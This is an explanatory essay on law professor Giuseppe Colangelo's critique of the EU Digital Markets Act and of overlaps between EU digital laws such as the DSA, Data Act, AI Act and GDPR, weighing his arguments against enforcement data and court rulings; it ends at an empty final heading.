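# Giuseppe Colangelo's case against regulating digital markets in advance, and his critique of the EU model

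## Who is Giuseppe Colangelo, and what does he object to in EU digital law?

Giuseppe Colangelo is an Italian professor of law and economics who consistently criticizes how the European Union regulates large technology firms. He argues that the EU sets detailed rules for digital markets too early and adds them to laws that already cover the same conduct. He would rely mostly on competition law, under which authorities judge what a firm has done case by case and by its effects. He objects mainly to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the 2022 regulation that imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms.

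### Posts and institutes

Colangelo comes from Potenza, in southern Italy, and teaches at the University of Basilicata in the same region. His usual title is Jean Monnet Professor of European Innovation Policy, a teaching post that the EU partly funds for a fixed term. Luiss, the Rome university where he earned his law degree and doctorate, dates his chair from 2015 to 2018, but later biographies still use the title.

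He is also a fellow of the Transatlantic Technology Law Forum, a joint venture of Stanford Law School and the University of Vienna. Some profiles wrongly describe this as a Stanford professorship. Competition Policy International's author page, *Giuseppe Colangelo*, places his Jean Monnet chair at Stanford, but Stanford Law School's own page, *Giuseppe Colangelo*, lists him as an affiliate who joined the forum in August 2017.

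Think tanks publish much of his policy writing. He was for years an academic affiliate of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, and ICLE (2025) announced on 5 November 2025 that he had become its senior scholar of competition policy. The centre describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, and says it promotes the use in public debate of law and economics, the study of legal rules through their economic consequences. Its announcement does not name its funders.

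In Italy he writes for the Istituto Bruno Leoni, a free-market think tank. He contributed a chapter to *Le sfide delle politiche digitali in Europa*, a book edited by Sileoni and Stagnaro (2024) and published by the institute's press. In their preface, which gives a fair idea of the institute's outlook, the editors argue that competition does not generally need the state's active help, and that the state should mostly check firms' behaviour afterwards, case by case. The book also carries a line thanking Meta for supporting its production. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and is one of the firms that the DMA binds. Its support for the book doesn't show whether Colangelo's arguments are right, and he had been writing on the subject in academic journals since 2021.

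A later version of the chapter came out in English through EPICENTER, a network of think tanks that includes Timbro in Sweden and the Lithuanian Free Market Institute. EPICENTER's *Innovation Competition and the Risks of Overregulation* (2025) describes the network as politically independent and free of taxpayer funding. The paper also warns that the DMA could lock digital markets into rigid structures. Colangelo's think-tank work therefore appears alongside that of people who mostly share his suspicion of regulation and agree with some of what he says about the DMA.

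### Rules in advance and judgment afterwards

The dispute is largely about when the law should step in. Ex ante regulation tells firms in advance what they must and must not do, without waiting for proof of harm. For example, a city can order every restaurant to keep its meat below five degrees and fine any that does not, whether or not a customer falls ill. Under ex post enforcement, an authority or court acts after the conduct has occurred, on proof that it broke a general rule. The city would leave storage to the cooks and prosecute a restaurant whose food had made someone sick. The temperature rule is quick to apply, but it also catches a cook who cures ham safely at room temperature. Prosecution would leave that cook alone, but it happens only after someone has fallen ill.

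EU competition law on powerful firms works mostly in the second way. Article 102 of the EU Treaty is a general ban on abusing a dominant position. To win a case, an authority has to define the relevant market, meaning the products that customers treat as substitutes, and show that the firm dominates it. It must then show that the conduct harms competition or is likely to, and weigh any benefits. Lawyers call this last part effects-based analysis because it judges conduct by its effects rather than its form.

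Suppose a search engine puts its own map service above those of its rivals. This is self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. An authority that follows the effects-based method asks whether rival map services lost business as a result, and whether users gained from a quicker answer. Under the DMA, the authority doesn't have to ask either question, because the regulation bans a gatekeeper from ranking its own services more favourably than those of others.

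EU lawmakers had a reason for dropping those questions. Many digital services become more attractive as more people use them, which economists call a network effect, and a firm that gets ahead can become very hard to dislodge. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a 2026 white paper critical of the DMA, fairly states the premise that antitrust cases take so long that a firm's power may have become entrenched by the time the authority acts. Sileoni and Stagnaro, who are also critical of the regulation, grant that the arguments about network effects and economies of scale are serious, but deny that a new set of duties and bans was the only possible answer.

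In his chapter for Stagnaro and Năsulea's *Digital Revival?* (2025), the EPICENTER report, Colangelo accepts that ex ante regulation deals better than antitrust with problems that arise from the structure of a market. The usual example is a network that no rival can afford to duplicate, such as the telephone lines of a few decades ago. He also concedes that regulators are, at least in theory, better equipped to set the terms on which one firm must give others access to its infrastructure. He objects to the DMA because he thinks it answers a supposed failure of antitrust enforcement rather than a failure of the market, which he considers a poor reason for regulation.

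### What the four laws do

The DMA applies to gatekeepers, firms that the European Commission designates, mainly because of their size, as controlling an important gateway between businesses and users. Only firms that provide a core platform service, such as search or another type listed in the DMA, can be designated. The Commission first designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, and later added Booking.com. Gatekeepers may not, for instance, combine users' personal data across their services without consent or require businesses to use their payment systems. They must also offer interoperability, which means letting other firms' products work with their operating systems, free of charge.

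The DMA has applied since May 2023, but the first gatekeepers had until March 2024 to comply, and Brussels Signal's *EU tech law struggles to cope with Big Tech behemoths* (2025) dates the law from March 2024.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers content and user safety, and leaves market power to other laws. It applies to nearly every kind of online intermediary, with duties that grow with the service's role and size. Hosting services must let people report illegal content, and platforms must also run a complaints system. The heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must, among other things, assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, undergo a yearly independent audit and give vetted researchers access to internal data, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*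 (2026). The DSA has applied in full since 17 February 2024. On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT in the top tier, making it the first AI chatbot there, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

The Data Act covers data generated by connected products, such as cars and factory machines. Whoever holds the data, often the manufacturer, must give the product's user access to it and pass it to another company if the user asks. The act also requires cloud providers to make it easier for customers to leave. Most of the act has applied since 12 September 2025.

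The AI Act sorts uses of artificial intelligence by risk. In their chapter on the act in Stagnaro and Năsulea, Diana Năsulea and William Hongsong Wang explain that it bans the riskiest uses outright, such as social scoring by governments. It requires risk assessments and human oversight for "high-risk" uses in fields such as health care, education, policing and employment. Most other uses face light duties or none. The act binds companies that develop AI systems and organisations that use them, whatever their size. The US think tank ITIF notes in *EU Should Resist Calls to Regulate AI Under the DMA* (2025) that the act entered into force in August 2024 and the first bans followed in early 2025. Other duties take effect in stages.

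Behind all four stands the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which governs what anyone may do with personal data.

Colangelo's main argument, that antitrust law already covers the same conduct, applies much better to the DMA than to the AI Act or the DSA. The DMA's list of duties closely follows earlier antitrust cases. Article 102 does not deal with biometric surveillance or illegal posts, so a critic of the AI Act or the DSA needs other arguments, about cost, vagueness or timing.

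### His writing from 2021 to 2026

Colangelo took up the subject while the EU institutions were still negotiating the DMA. In 2021 he and Marco Cappai published *Taming Digital Gatekeepers* in *Computer Law & Security Review*, on what they called a "more regulatory approach" to antitrust law. He wrote two later papers alone. *A Liaison Dangereuse* (2022) examines the uneasy coexistence of the DMA and antitrust enforcement, and *Antitrust Unchained* (2023) deals with the EU's case against self-preferencing.

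In that third article, he turned from the new regulation to competition law itself. Colangelo's posts on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market include one arguing against treating self-preferencing as a new antitrust offence and another, on the German competition authority's case against Amazon, titled *Still Haven't Found What the Bundeskartellamt Is Looking For*. His criticism extends to competition authorities as well as regulators because he is defending effects-based analysis, which an antitrust authority can abandon as easily as a legislator can.

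Colangelo's 2024 Bruno Leoni chapter is subtitled "counter-history of the DMA". Its title also plays on the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad because firms or governments outside the EU adopt them. In the 2025 EPICENTER version, he adds that few countries have copied the DMA and that some EU members have adopted their own national rules. EsadeGeo's *Implementing the Digital Markets Act* (2026), a Spanish policy brief that is not hostile to the DMA's aims, cites his 2025 work with Alba Ribera Martínez for the point that uniform duties can affect different markets and technologies unevenly.

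In 2026 he turned to AI, prompted by the Commission's first review of the DMA, which found the regulation fit for purpose and proposed no amendments. In Truth on the Market's *The DMA's AI Dilemma*, he replies that the Commission is "both right and wrong". He argues that lawmakers drafted the DMA without AI assistants in mind and that it may become outdated sooner than they expected. The DMA may well cover AI that an existing gatekeeper builds into its services, but it does not clearly cover a new company that offers only an AI assistant.

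The ICLE white paper develops the same argument at length, in places in almost the same words, but it is less one-sided than the 2025 chapter. It warns that rules imposed too soon could discourage experiments in an unsettled market, but also acknowledges that waiting too long may let new gatekeepers entrench themselves. The fear of acting too late is what led the EU to write the DMA.

Colangelo has written much less about the DSA and the AI Act. Of the twelve most recent posts in his archive, one discusses the DSA. That post, *One AI, Two Rulebooks*, is about the Commission's decision to classify ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". He points out that ChatGPT also drafts memos and plans trips, and treats the label as a sign of a larger problem. None of the twelve titles mentions the AI Act, although one post is about a French proposal on copyright and AI training. The white paper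 mentions the DSA only in passing, noting that AI applications can resemble search engines and still be hard to fit into existing legal categories.

Other people wrote most of the criticism of those two laws that appears next to his name. In Stagnaro and Năsulea, Colangelo wrote only the chapter on the DMA's theoretical background. The report's proposals for reforming the DMA come from the Polish legal analyst Piotr Oliński, whose approach is rather different. Oliński thinks it is far too early to judge whether the DMA works. If it achieves little, he would consider separating gatekeepers' related services from one another, a much deeper intervention than anything the DMA now requires.

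## Why does he prefer case-by-case competition law to the Digital Markets Act?

Colangelo objects that the DMA responds to a failure of antitrust rather than of the market. In his 2025 chapter for Stagnaro and Năsulea, he argues that lawmakers should regulate any market only when it has failed, meaning that neither normal competition nor the usual rules against anticompetitive conduct can cope. He argues that the DMA doesn't meet this condition, citing its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons), in which the lawmakers complain that antitrust cases are slow and complex.

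Colangelo finds support for his view in the DMA's list of duties. Each one, he writes, matches an investigation that the Commission or a national authority had already opened, so closely that the case is easy to identify. If competition law already reached this conduct, the DMA adds only a faster way to forbid it. Colangelo calls this "close to summary justice" because the DMA saves time by skipping the investigation that Article 102 requires. He could accept regulation that was temporary, flexible and limited to structural problems, but he doesn't think the DMA fits that description.

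His own definition of market failure creates a problem for his argument. By that definition, a market has failed when neither competition nor the ordinary rules can cope. A real failure of antitrust is then part of a market failure, and lawmakers' complaints about slow cases are relevant evidence. His conclusion therefore depends on whether competition in these markets is weak for structural reasons and whether antitrust can deal with that.

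Fletcher, Crémer and colleagues (2024), in *The Effective Use of Economics in the EU Digital Markets Act*, think that competition is structurally weak and that antitrust is not enough. They are nine economists and lawyers, some of whom had recommended rules of this kind before the DMA existed. They borrow the economist Joe Bain's distinction between "deterred" and "blockaded" entry. Entry is deterred when a powerful firm does something to keep rivals out, such as signing exclusive contracts, and an authority can forbid that. It is blockaded when network effects, economies of scale and stores of user data would keep rivals out even if the firm behaved perfectly, so forbidding misconduct would not open the market. Fletcher and colleagues would use measures such as interoperability and data portability, which they think authorities are highly unlikely to obtain through standard competition cases.

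This also weakens the claim that the DMA merely restates old cases. The ban on self-preferencing closely follows the Google Shopping case, but Meta's duty to let WhatsApp exchange messages with rival apps is aimed at a network effect and applies whether or not Meta has abused a dominant position.

### What an authority has to prove

Suppose a search engine ranks its own hotel-booking service above independent booking sites. The Commission could act under Article 6(5), the DMA's ban on self-preferencing, or bring a case under Article 102, where it would have to prove more.

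| | Article 102 | DMA Article 6(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Which services users treat as substitutes for this search engine | Nothing, because the law already lists search engines as a core platform service |
| Power | That the firm dominates that market | That the firm is a designated gatekeeper for search, which the Commission has settled beforehand |
| Conduct | That the ranking departs from normal competition | That the firm ranks its own service more favourably than similar services of others |
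| Effect | That the ranking harms competition or is likely to | Nothing |
| Benefits | An answer to the firm's evidence that users gain | Nothing, because the firm cannot use this defence |

The Commission presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years or a market value of €75 billion. Fletcher and colleagues stress that the standard of proof has not dropped. The Commission must still prove a breach, but it has fewer elements to prove.

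Under Article 102, the firm's economists can dispute something in nearly every row of the table. The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that an authority must examine any study a company submits and explain why it finds the study unconvincing. A company may also argue that its conduct made the market more efficient. Colangelo regards the loss of this defence under the Digital Markets Act as serious, but Fletcher and colleagues note that no company had ever won with it. The defence may matter more indirectly, since courts tend to demand stronger proof of harm when the conduct has clear benefits.

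Article 102 is more likely than the Digital Markets Act to miss harm. If the search engine buries a new booking site before it has many customers, there are few lost sales to measure, and the authority has to argue about how competition would have developed. Fletcher and colleagues say such harm can be very serious and still be too uncertain to prove in court. They accept that requiring so much evidence protects firms against mistaken convictions, but think it has left too much bad conduct unpunished.

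Article 6(5) is more likely than Article 102 to ban something useful. To comply with it, Google removed some links to its own Maps, Shopping and Flights services from its results page. ICLE's unsigned paper *The Commission’s Seven Claims, Tested* cites a 2025 study of the change by Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi, who found that searches for mapping services rose by 21%, with no comparable rise in traffic to competing services. If that is right, the change removed a shortcut for users and did little for Google's rivals. Under Article 102, Google could have put such evidence to the authority before any decision against it.

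The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published with its first review of the DMA, also includes reports from trade associations that small hospitality businesses lost 20–30% of their web traffic or direct sales and that some retailers lost 40–50% of their unpaid search traffic. The associations, which are interested parties, say that Google's changes made booking and comparison sites, some of them owned by gatekeepers, more visible at these businesses' expense. The Commission replied that it had not endorsed Google's redesign and that Google could comply without making the service worse.

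The DMA can also miss harm when a firm falls outside its thresholds or invents a practice that is not on the list. The listed duties are also less clear than they look. Fletcher and colleagues give the example of Amazon ranking products partly by speed of delivery. Customers value speed, but the criterion also helps sellers who use Amazon's own logistics, and Article 6(5) doesn't specify whether this counts as self-preferencing. Fletcher and colleagues suggest measuring how much customers care about fast delivery. Doing so would bring back some of the economic analysis that the lawmakers wanted to avoid.

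### Has antitrust failed?

Critics say that antitrust is too slow, that authorities enforce it too weakly and that its remedies don't work. Colangelo answers each complaint in the chapter.

Colangelo says that critics who call competition law too slow rely on one case, Google Shopping. The Commission took about seven years to decide in 2017 that Google had abused its position by favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice gave the final judgment only in September 2024. Colangelo calls the case an outlier. He writes that the average length of all EU antitrust investigations of digital platforms is around two years, but he gives no source for this figure.

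Fletcher and colleagues cite a very different figure. Excluding cases closed by accepting a company's promises, the Commission's Article 102 cases since 2015 took a median of 7.4 years, up from four years between 1990 and 2005. Both figures could be right, because Colangelo counts only cases against digital platforms and includes those brought by national authorities, while the 7.4 years cover Commission cases in every industry. He also doesn't say whether he includes settled cases, which would lower his average. But by Fletcher and colleagues' measure, Google Shopping was ordinary in length for a contested case. Contested cases like it matter most here because the largest platforms operate across the whole EU and can afford to fight.

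On weak enforcement, Colangelo points out that the authorities won almost all the cases from which the DMA's duties derive. This shows that Article 102 can reach the conduct, but it is much weaker evidence that authorities enforce it enough, because they choose which cases to bring. An authority with a small budget will pick the cases it expects to win, so it can have a high success rate while a great deal of conduct goes unchallenged. Fletcher and colleagues add that businesses often hesitate to complain about a platform they depend on. A victory may not deter other firms either, since each judgment depends on its own facts and the next company can argue that its conduct is different.

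Colangelo concedes most to the complaint about remedies, which he calls the most relevant of the three and the hardest to answer. He illustrates it with Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel wanted its app JuicePass, which helps drivers find and book charging stations, to work on Android Auto, but Google refused. The Italian competition authority suspected that Google was protecting Google Maps, and in April 2021 it penalised Google and ordered it to develop a software template for all apps of this type.

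Google challenged the order, and Italy's highest administrative court asked the EU Court of Justice whether Google could refuse because the template didn't yet exist, and whether the authority had to work out how long it would take to build. It also asked whether Google had to serve the needs of the market in general or those of the company that made the request. Colangelo thinks these questions show the limits of antitrust. Unless someone sets the technical and financial terms of an order to interoperate, the platform can formally comply and still obstruct its rivals. He expected the DMA to deal with such disputes more quickly because it expressly requires interoperability.

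The Court ruled on 25 February 2025, after he had written the chapter. Colangelo (2025) summarises the judgment in *Vivere pericolosamente*, a paper for the Istituto Bruno Leoni. A dominant firm must give others access and make its platform interoperable if it designed the platform for outside companies to use. It may refuse if access is technically impossible or would damage the platform's integrity or security. The ruling partly supports his case, since it confirms that Article 102 can require interoperability. But it came almost four years after the Italian authority's decision, and the dispute then had to go back to the Italian court.

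Colangelo doubts that the DMA will do much better, because he thinks the Commission cannot determine exactly what compliance should be. This is wrong for many of the duties. Article 8 lets the Commission specify, within six months, the measures a gatekeeper must take under Articles 6 and 7, which include the interoperability duties. In March 2025 it used this power to require Apple to open nine iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, such as smartwatches and earbuds. The Commission says Apple had opened several of them by December, though Apple has also appealed. Colangelo's criticism fits Article 5 better, since lawmakers thought its duties were clear enough to need no specification.

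### Interoperability and security

Opening a phone to outside software can also expose its owner to fraud and data theft. Colangelo addresses this problem in the same March 2025 paper, which EPICENTER published in English as *Living Dangerously*. He asks the Commission to aim for what economists call a constrained optimum, which here means as much competition as possible while keeping security adequate. That may be less competition than would be possible if security didn't matter.

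He thinks the right balance depends on the business model. Apple built a closed system and Google a more open one, yet the DMA puts the same duties on both. He wants the Commission to allow for this difference when it assesses what each company proposes. He also argues that only the companies have the technical knowledge to design safe solutions, and that they must not use security as an excuse not to follow the rules.

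His model is open banking, where EU law makes banks share a customer's account data with authorised payment firms if the customer asks. Lawmakers also required two-factor authentication, such as a password and a fingerprint, and the Commission later found that this had reduced fraud. Colangelo doesn't claim that the technical standards would carry over to phones, but he takes the example as proof that access and safety can go together. This is a more favourable view of regulation than the one in his chapter. The chapter also describes the DMA's duties as absolute, whereas the paper acknowledges that gatekeepers may take necessary and proportionate measures to protect their users.

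ICLE takes a harder line. For example, it repeats a figure from Google's DMA compliance workshop, that the risk of meeting malware is about 50 times higher with apps from other sources than with apps from the Play Store. But Android users could already install apps from outside the Play Store before the DMA, and Google told the Commission that it had not changed its policies on this. The figure therefore shows that outside apps carry a risk, but not that the DMA has increased it.

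### Fines and lawsuits under the DMA

Supporters of regulating in advance hope that firms will obey the rules without a lawsuit. In *Beyond Breakups*, a commentary from Bocconi University, Decarolis (2025) argues that clear rules can stop dominance from turning into abuse. He is mainly answering proposals to break up large technology firms or tax their advertising, so he says little about effects-based analysis. He writes that the DMA will work only with consistent enforcement and legal clarity, and he wants the EU to clarify ambiguous provisions.

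Colangelo predicted that the DMA would reproduce the litigation it was supposed to replace. By the DMA's first review in April 2026, the Commission had opened seven proceedings for non-compliance. It had fined Apple and Meta €700 million in total in April 2025, and had closed another case after Apple redesigned the screen on which iPhone users choose a browser. The other four were still open. Apple and Meta had appealed against their fines. Apple had also appealed against both decisions specifying its interoperability duties.

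Two of the open cases ended on 23 July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* that the penalty was Google's first under the DMA and covered its search rankings and its restrictions on app developers in the Play Store. The Commission went ahead although the United States was threatening new tariffs, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). DMA fines now total almost €1.6 billion. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

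The search decision is a real version of the hotel example. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found that Google favours its own shopping, flight, train and lodging services in its rankings. The Commission opened the investigation in March 2024 and took about two years and four months to reach a decision. That is a third of the time Google Shopping took, but longer than the two years Colangelo gives as the average for antitrust. The DMA cases against Apple and Meta took about 13 months.

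He was right that litigation would continue, but counting lawsuits leaves out the changes companies made without one. For example, after talks with the Commission, Google stopped requiring people to have a Gmail address to use Android, YouTube or Google Play.

### Results after two years

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that the DMA has made digital markets fairer and easier to enter. The staff document behind it gives the supporting figures. The browser maker Aloha reported a 250% increase in new users after phones began to show a choice of browsers, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. At some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refuse to let the company combine their personal data. Epic Games, which runs an alternative app store, said that the share of iPhone users who gave up while installing the store fell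 from 65% to 25% after Apple simplified the process.

Other results are limited. Apple received 102 requests for interoperability between May and December 2025, and its compliance report lists solutions for 22. Google had received 57 and released no solutions in response. Only two small messaging apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, have connected to WhatsApp. Google must offer its search data to rival search engines, but the Commission found "no meaningful uptake".

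ICLE objects that the Commission never shows what would have happened without the DMA. It adds that the browser figures come from the companies that benefit, and that a large percentage rise from a small base may mean very few additional users. It also accuses the Commission of counting new app stores and consent screens instead of asking whether users got lower prices or better products, and of leaving out drawbacks such as the extra map searches.

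These are good objections to the browser figures. They have less force against the app stores, because Apple allowed only its own store on iPhones before the DMA and opened iPhones to other stores to comply. The fall in Epic's drop-off rate also followed a specific change Apple made while under investigation, though Epic has an obvious interest here. ICLE goes too far when it marks the Commission's claim of measurable gains as "refuted". Its objections show only that the Commission has not proved that users are better off overall.

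In the review, the European Commission also compares the DMA with case-by-case enforcement, which Colangelo prefers. It says that case-by-case enforcement would have cost more and taken significantly longer to achieve the same results, if it could have achieved them at all. It cites its 2020 impact assessment, written before the DMA existed, and offers no new measurements. The 7.4-year median and the Android Auto case make the claim about time plausible, but the Commission gives no comparable figures for cost.

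## Do overlapping EU laws create legal uncertainty?

The DMA applies alongside competition law, so the Commission and national competition authorities can still bring Article 102 cases against a gatekeeper. The same company also answers to the authorities for data protection and AI. Colangelo thinks this leaves firms unsure what they may do. Much of his case is joint work, set out by Aralu, Auer and colleagues (2026) in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, in reply to a Commission consultation. He is one of the six signatories, all from ICLE.

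Overlapping laws cause harm only if they conflict or their requirements are unclear. For example, a restaurant can satisfy both a hygiene inspector and a fire inspector unless one orders the kitchen door shut and the other orders it open, or neither will say what counts as shut.

### Two punishments for the same conduct

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids double jeopardy, which means prosecuting or punishing anyone twice for the same conduct, and companies facing heavy fines can also rely on this protection. Colangelo sees a risk of double jeopardy because the DMA's duties came out of antitrust cases. A gatekeeper that breaks one of them may also have broken Article 102 or a national competition law, although only the antitrust authority has to prove harmful effects. Aralu and colleagues cover the argument in one sentence and cite two articles that Colangelo wrote alone, *A Liaison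 Dangereuse* and *Trendy Antitrust for Digital Markets* (2024).

Apple's fines show that the two laws can cover similar conduct. In March 2024 the Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion under Article 102 for stopping music-streaming apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million under the DMA for similar restrictions on app developers in general. But the first fine covered the years before Apple had to comply with the DMA, so the two probably don't count as punishments for the same conduct.

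In two judgments of 22 March 2022, the EU Court of Justice set the current test for when authorities can pursue a company twice over the same conduct. In *bpost*, the Belgian postal regulator and competition authority had each fined the postal company bpost over the same discount scheme. The Court held that whether conduct is the same depends on the facts, whatever legal name each authority gives it. It also held that the law may allow a second set of proceedings if the two laws pursue different, complementary aims, the company can foresee that both authorities may act, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties fit the seriousness of the offence.

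In *Nordzucker*, the German and Austrian competition authorities pursued the same sugar cartel. Both were enforcing the same ban, so the Court saw no separate aim that could justify punishing the same facts twice. Austria could proceed only if the German decision had not covered the cartel's effects in Austria.

On balance, these judgments make Colangelo's argument harder to win, but their effect depends on the DMA's purpose. The recitals describe its aim as complementary to that of competition law but different from it. If the Court accepts this, *bpost* allows both fines, provided the authorities coordinate. If the Court decides that the DMA is in substance competition law, *Nordzucker* would rule out the second fine. The best argument for treating it as competition law is Colangelo's own history of the duties, though that history fits duties such as WhatsApp's less well. Under the recitals,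 the Commission should also take account of earlier fines for the same facts.

His complaint about national rules is stronger. The DMA forbids member states to impose further duties on gatekeepers to make markets fair and open, but it lets them apply national competition law, even where that law imposes further obligations on gatekeepers. Since 2021 the German competition authority has been able to ban listed practices by companies of "paramount significance" across markets. Since 2022 Italian law has presumed that businesses depend economically on the platforms they need to reach customers. Aralu and colleagues argue that such laws undermine the reason for the DMA, which was that platforms operating across borders need one set of rules.

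One of Colangelo's posts discusses the German competition authority's preliminary view that Amazon's pricing filters, which use algorithms to set price caps, may break both EU and national rules on abuse of dominance. Amazon's marketplace is also a core platform service under the DMA, so three sets of rules can govern how Amazon treats a seller. But the authority was partly applying competition law, which Colangelo prefers to the DMA. Repealing the DMA would leave this division between countries in place. A stricter ban on national additions would do more to end it, and would make the DMA more important.

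### A definition borrowed from another law

Suppose a woman wants the data from her connected heating system sent to an energy-saving service run by Google. The Data Act gives her the right to have the data sent to another company, such as a small start-up. However, Article 5(3) excludes firms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers under the DMA, including Google, and bars them from encouraging her to ask.

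If a user wants to take her data out of a Google service, Article 6(9) of the DMA requires Google to give it, free of charge, to her or to a company she authorises. But she can't use the Data Act to transfer data to a gatekeeper such as Google.

Aralu and colleagues call this regime asymmetric and see a tension between the two laws. The asymmetry is real, but Google can obey both laws by sharing data and not receiving it. Lawmakers intended this result because they feared that gatekeepers would add data from homes and cars to what they already hold, though they left manufacturers free to make their own agreements with gatekeepers. The example is therefore poor evidence of legal uncertainty, but better evidence of a disadvantage to users, who lose a choice that the Data Act gives them with other companies.

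Aralu and colleagues make a stronger argument about how the rule was made. The Commission assessed the Data Act's likely effects before the DMA had entered into force and before it had designated any gatekeepers, so they think it never properly studied the effects of borrowing the DMA's gatekeeper category. This can produce odd results. For example, Booking.com is a gatekeeper because of its travel-booking service, yet Article 5(3) also stops it from receiving data from someone's washing machine. Aralu and colleagues want a presumption against borrowing a category from another law unless lawmakers have studied how the two laws would interact. They also suggest protecting firms that try in good faith to reconcile conflicting duties.

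### Several laws restricting the same data

The legal scholar Michael Heller wrote in 1998 about the "tragedy of the anticommons", in which a resource goes to waste because too many people can each forbid its use. Aralu and colleagues apply the idea to data. If several authorities enforce separate restrictions, data that would be available under one law may remain unavailable because of another.

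Aralu and colleagues' main example is Article 5(2) of the DMA, which forbids gatekeepers to combine personal data across services without consent. If Meta wants to use a person's Instagram activity to choose the advertisements she sees on Facebook, the DMA requires her consent, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that consent to be specific, informed and freely given. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a company's dominance may mean that consent is not freely given. The GDPR offers other legal grounds for using data, but Article 5(2) excludes the two most useful to a business, performing a contract and pursuing "legitimate interests". The remaining grounds, such as protecting someone's life, rarely apply to advertising. Aralu and colleagues conclude that a lawful way to combine the data is largely unavailable in practice.

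That goes too far, because the Court said in the same judgment that dominance does not by itself prevent valid consent. The Commission's own figures on how many users refuse also imply that many others consent.

In October 2025, the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, published draft joint guidelines on the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR. Under the draft, gatekeepers should seek separate consent for each purpose, such as personalised advertising, personalised content and service development, but avoid tiring users with too many choices. Aralu and colleagues reasonably object that companies will struggle to do both, and that a badly designed series of consent requests could count as an aggressive practice under consumer law. This creates legal uncertainty because a company cannot tell in advance how many requests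 are too many.

The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias, and developers of general-purpose models to document how they train them. These duties can conflict with the GDPR. For instance, checking a recruitment tool for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, which the GDPR tightly restricts. The AI Act addresses this conflict by allowing developers of high-risk systems to use such data for bias checks under strict safeguards.

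A gatekeeper that trains a model on data from several of its services also has to consider the DMA. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on data from Facebook and Instagram, and found no breach of the DMA. A consumer association had asked for an urgent order, so the ruling is provisional, and Aralu and colleagues note that courts elsewhere may disagree. Still, in the one case they cite, the overlapping laws did not stop Meta from using the data.

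### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA in August 2026, adding a second set of duties for a company that the AI Act already covers. Colangelo points out in *One AI, Two Rulebooks* that search is only one of ChatGPT's functions.

The Commission based ChatGPT's DSA designation on its search function, which has about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But most people know ChatGPT mainly as a chat interface, which doesn't necessarily search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions. They think OpenAI may also have to assess risks from the chat function, as a "related system" of the search engine, but they leave the question open. The duties start in January 2027, so OpenAI has little time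 to find out how much of ChatGPT it must assess.

The law firm Burges Salmon warns that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act. The AI Act's recitals partly address this. If a model is part of a very large platform or search engine that complies with the DSA's risk rules, the model's developer is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless a significant risk appears that the DSA doesn't cover.

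Defenders of the two laws reply that the laws have different purposes. Law professor Natali Helberger, in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean*, explains that the AI Act deals with risks from the model itself, while the DSA can also cover the model's use to spread illegal content. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* makes a similar distinction between the services through which information circulates and the AI systems that make them work. This distinction is a good reason to have both laws, since a safe model can still be part of a service that spreads illegal material. But it doesn't justify making a company analyse the same risk twice in different formats.

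The classification may also matter under the DMA, which lists search engines among its core platform services but has no separate category for generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation is no longer far-fetched if OpenAI meets the thresholds. Being classified as a search engine could also benefit OpenAI. According to Search Engine Journal, a July 2026 DMA decision lets a chatbot that searches the web obtain Google's search data if it counts as a search engine under the DMA.

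### The European Parliament's study

The best independent support for the complaint comes from *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's industry committee. It found that many of the duties are reasonable individually, but are often duplicative, inconsistent or unclear when they apply to the same company and the same use of AI.

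A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants may have to assess the effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act and the effects on personal data under the GDPR. The two assessments differ in scope and procedure, and different authorities supervise them. Graux and colleagues also find it unclear how a company should correct or erase someone's data once it is embedded in a complex AI model. This is a more serious problem than having to do two assessments, because the company may not know how to comply at all.

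They think small companies may suffer more than multinationals, which can better absorb the cost. For now they recommend joint guidance and letting one assessment count under both laws, with a broader consolidation later. None of these proposals requires a return to case-by-case competition law. They also found little practical overlap between the AI Act and the DMA, since AI systems do not yet count as core platform services in their own right. Their evidence is therefore strongest for the AI Act and the GDPR, and weakest for the DMA, the law Colangelo criticises most.

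### The cost of compliance

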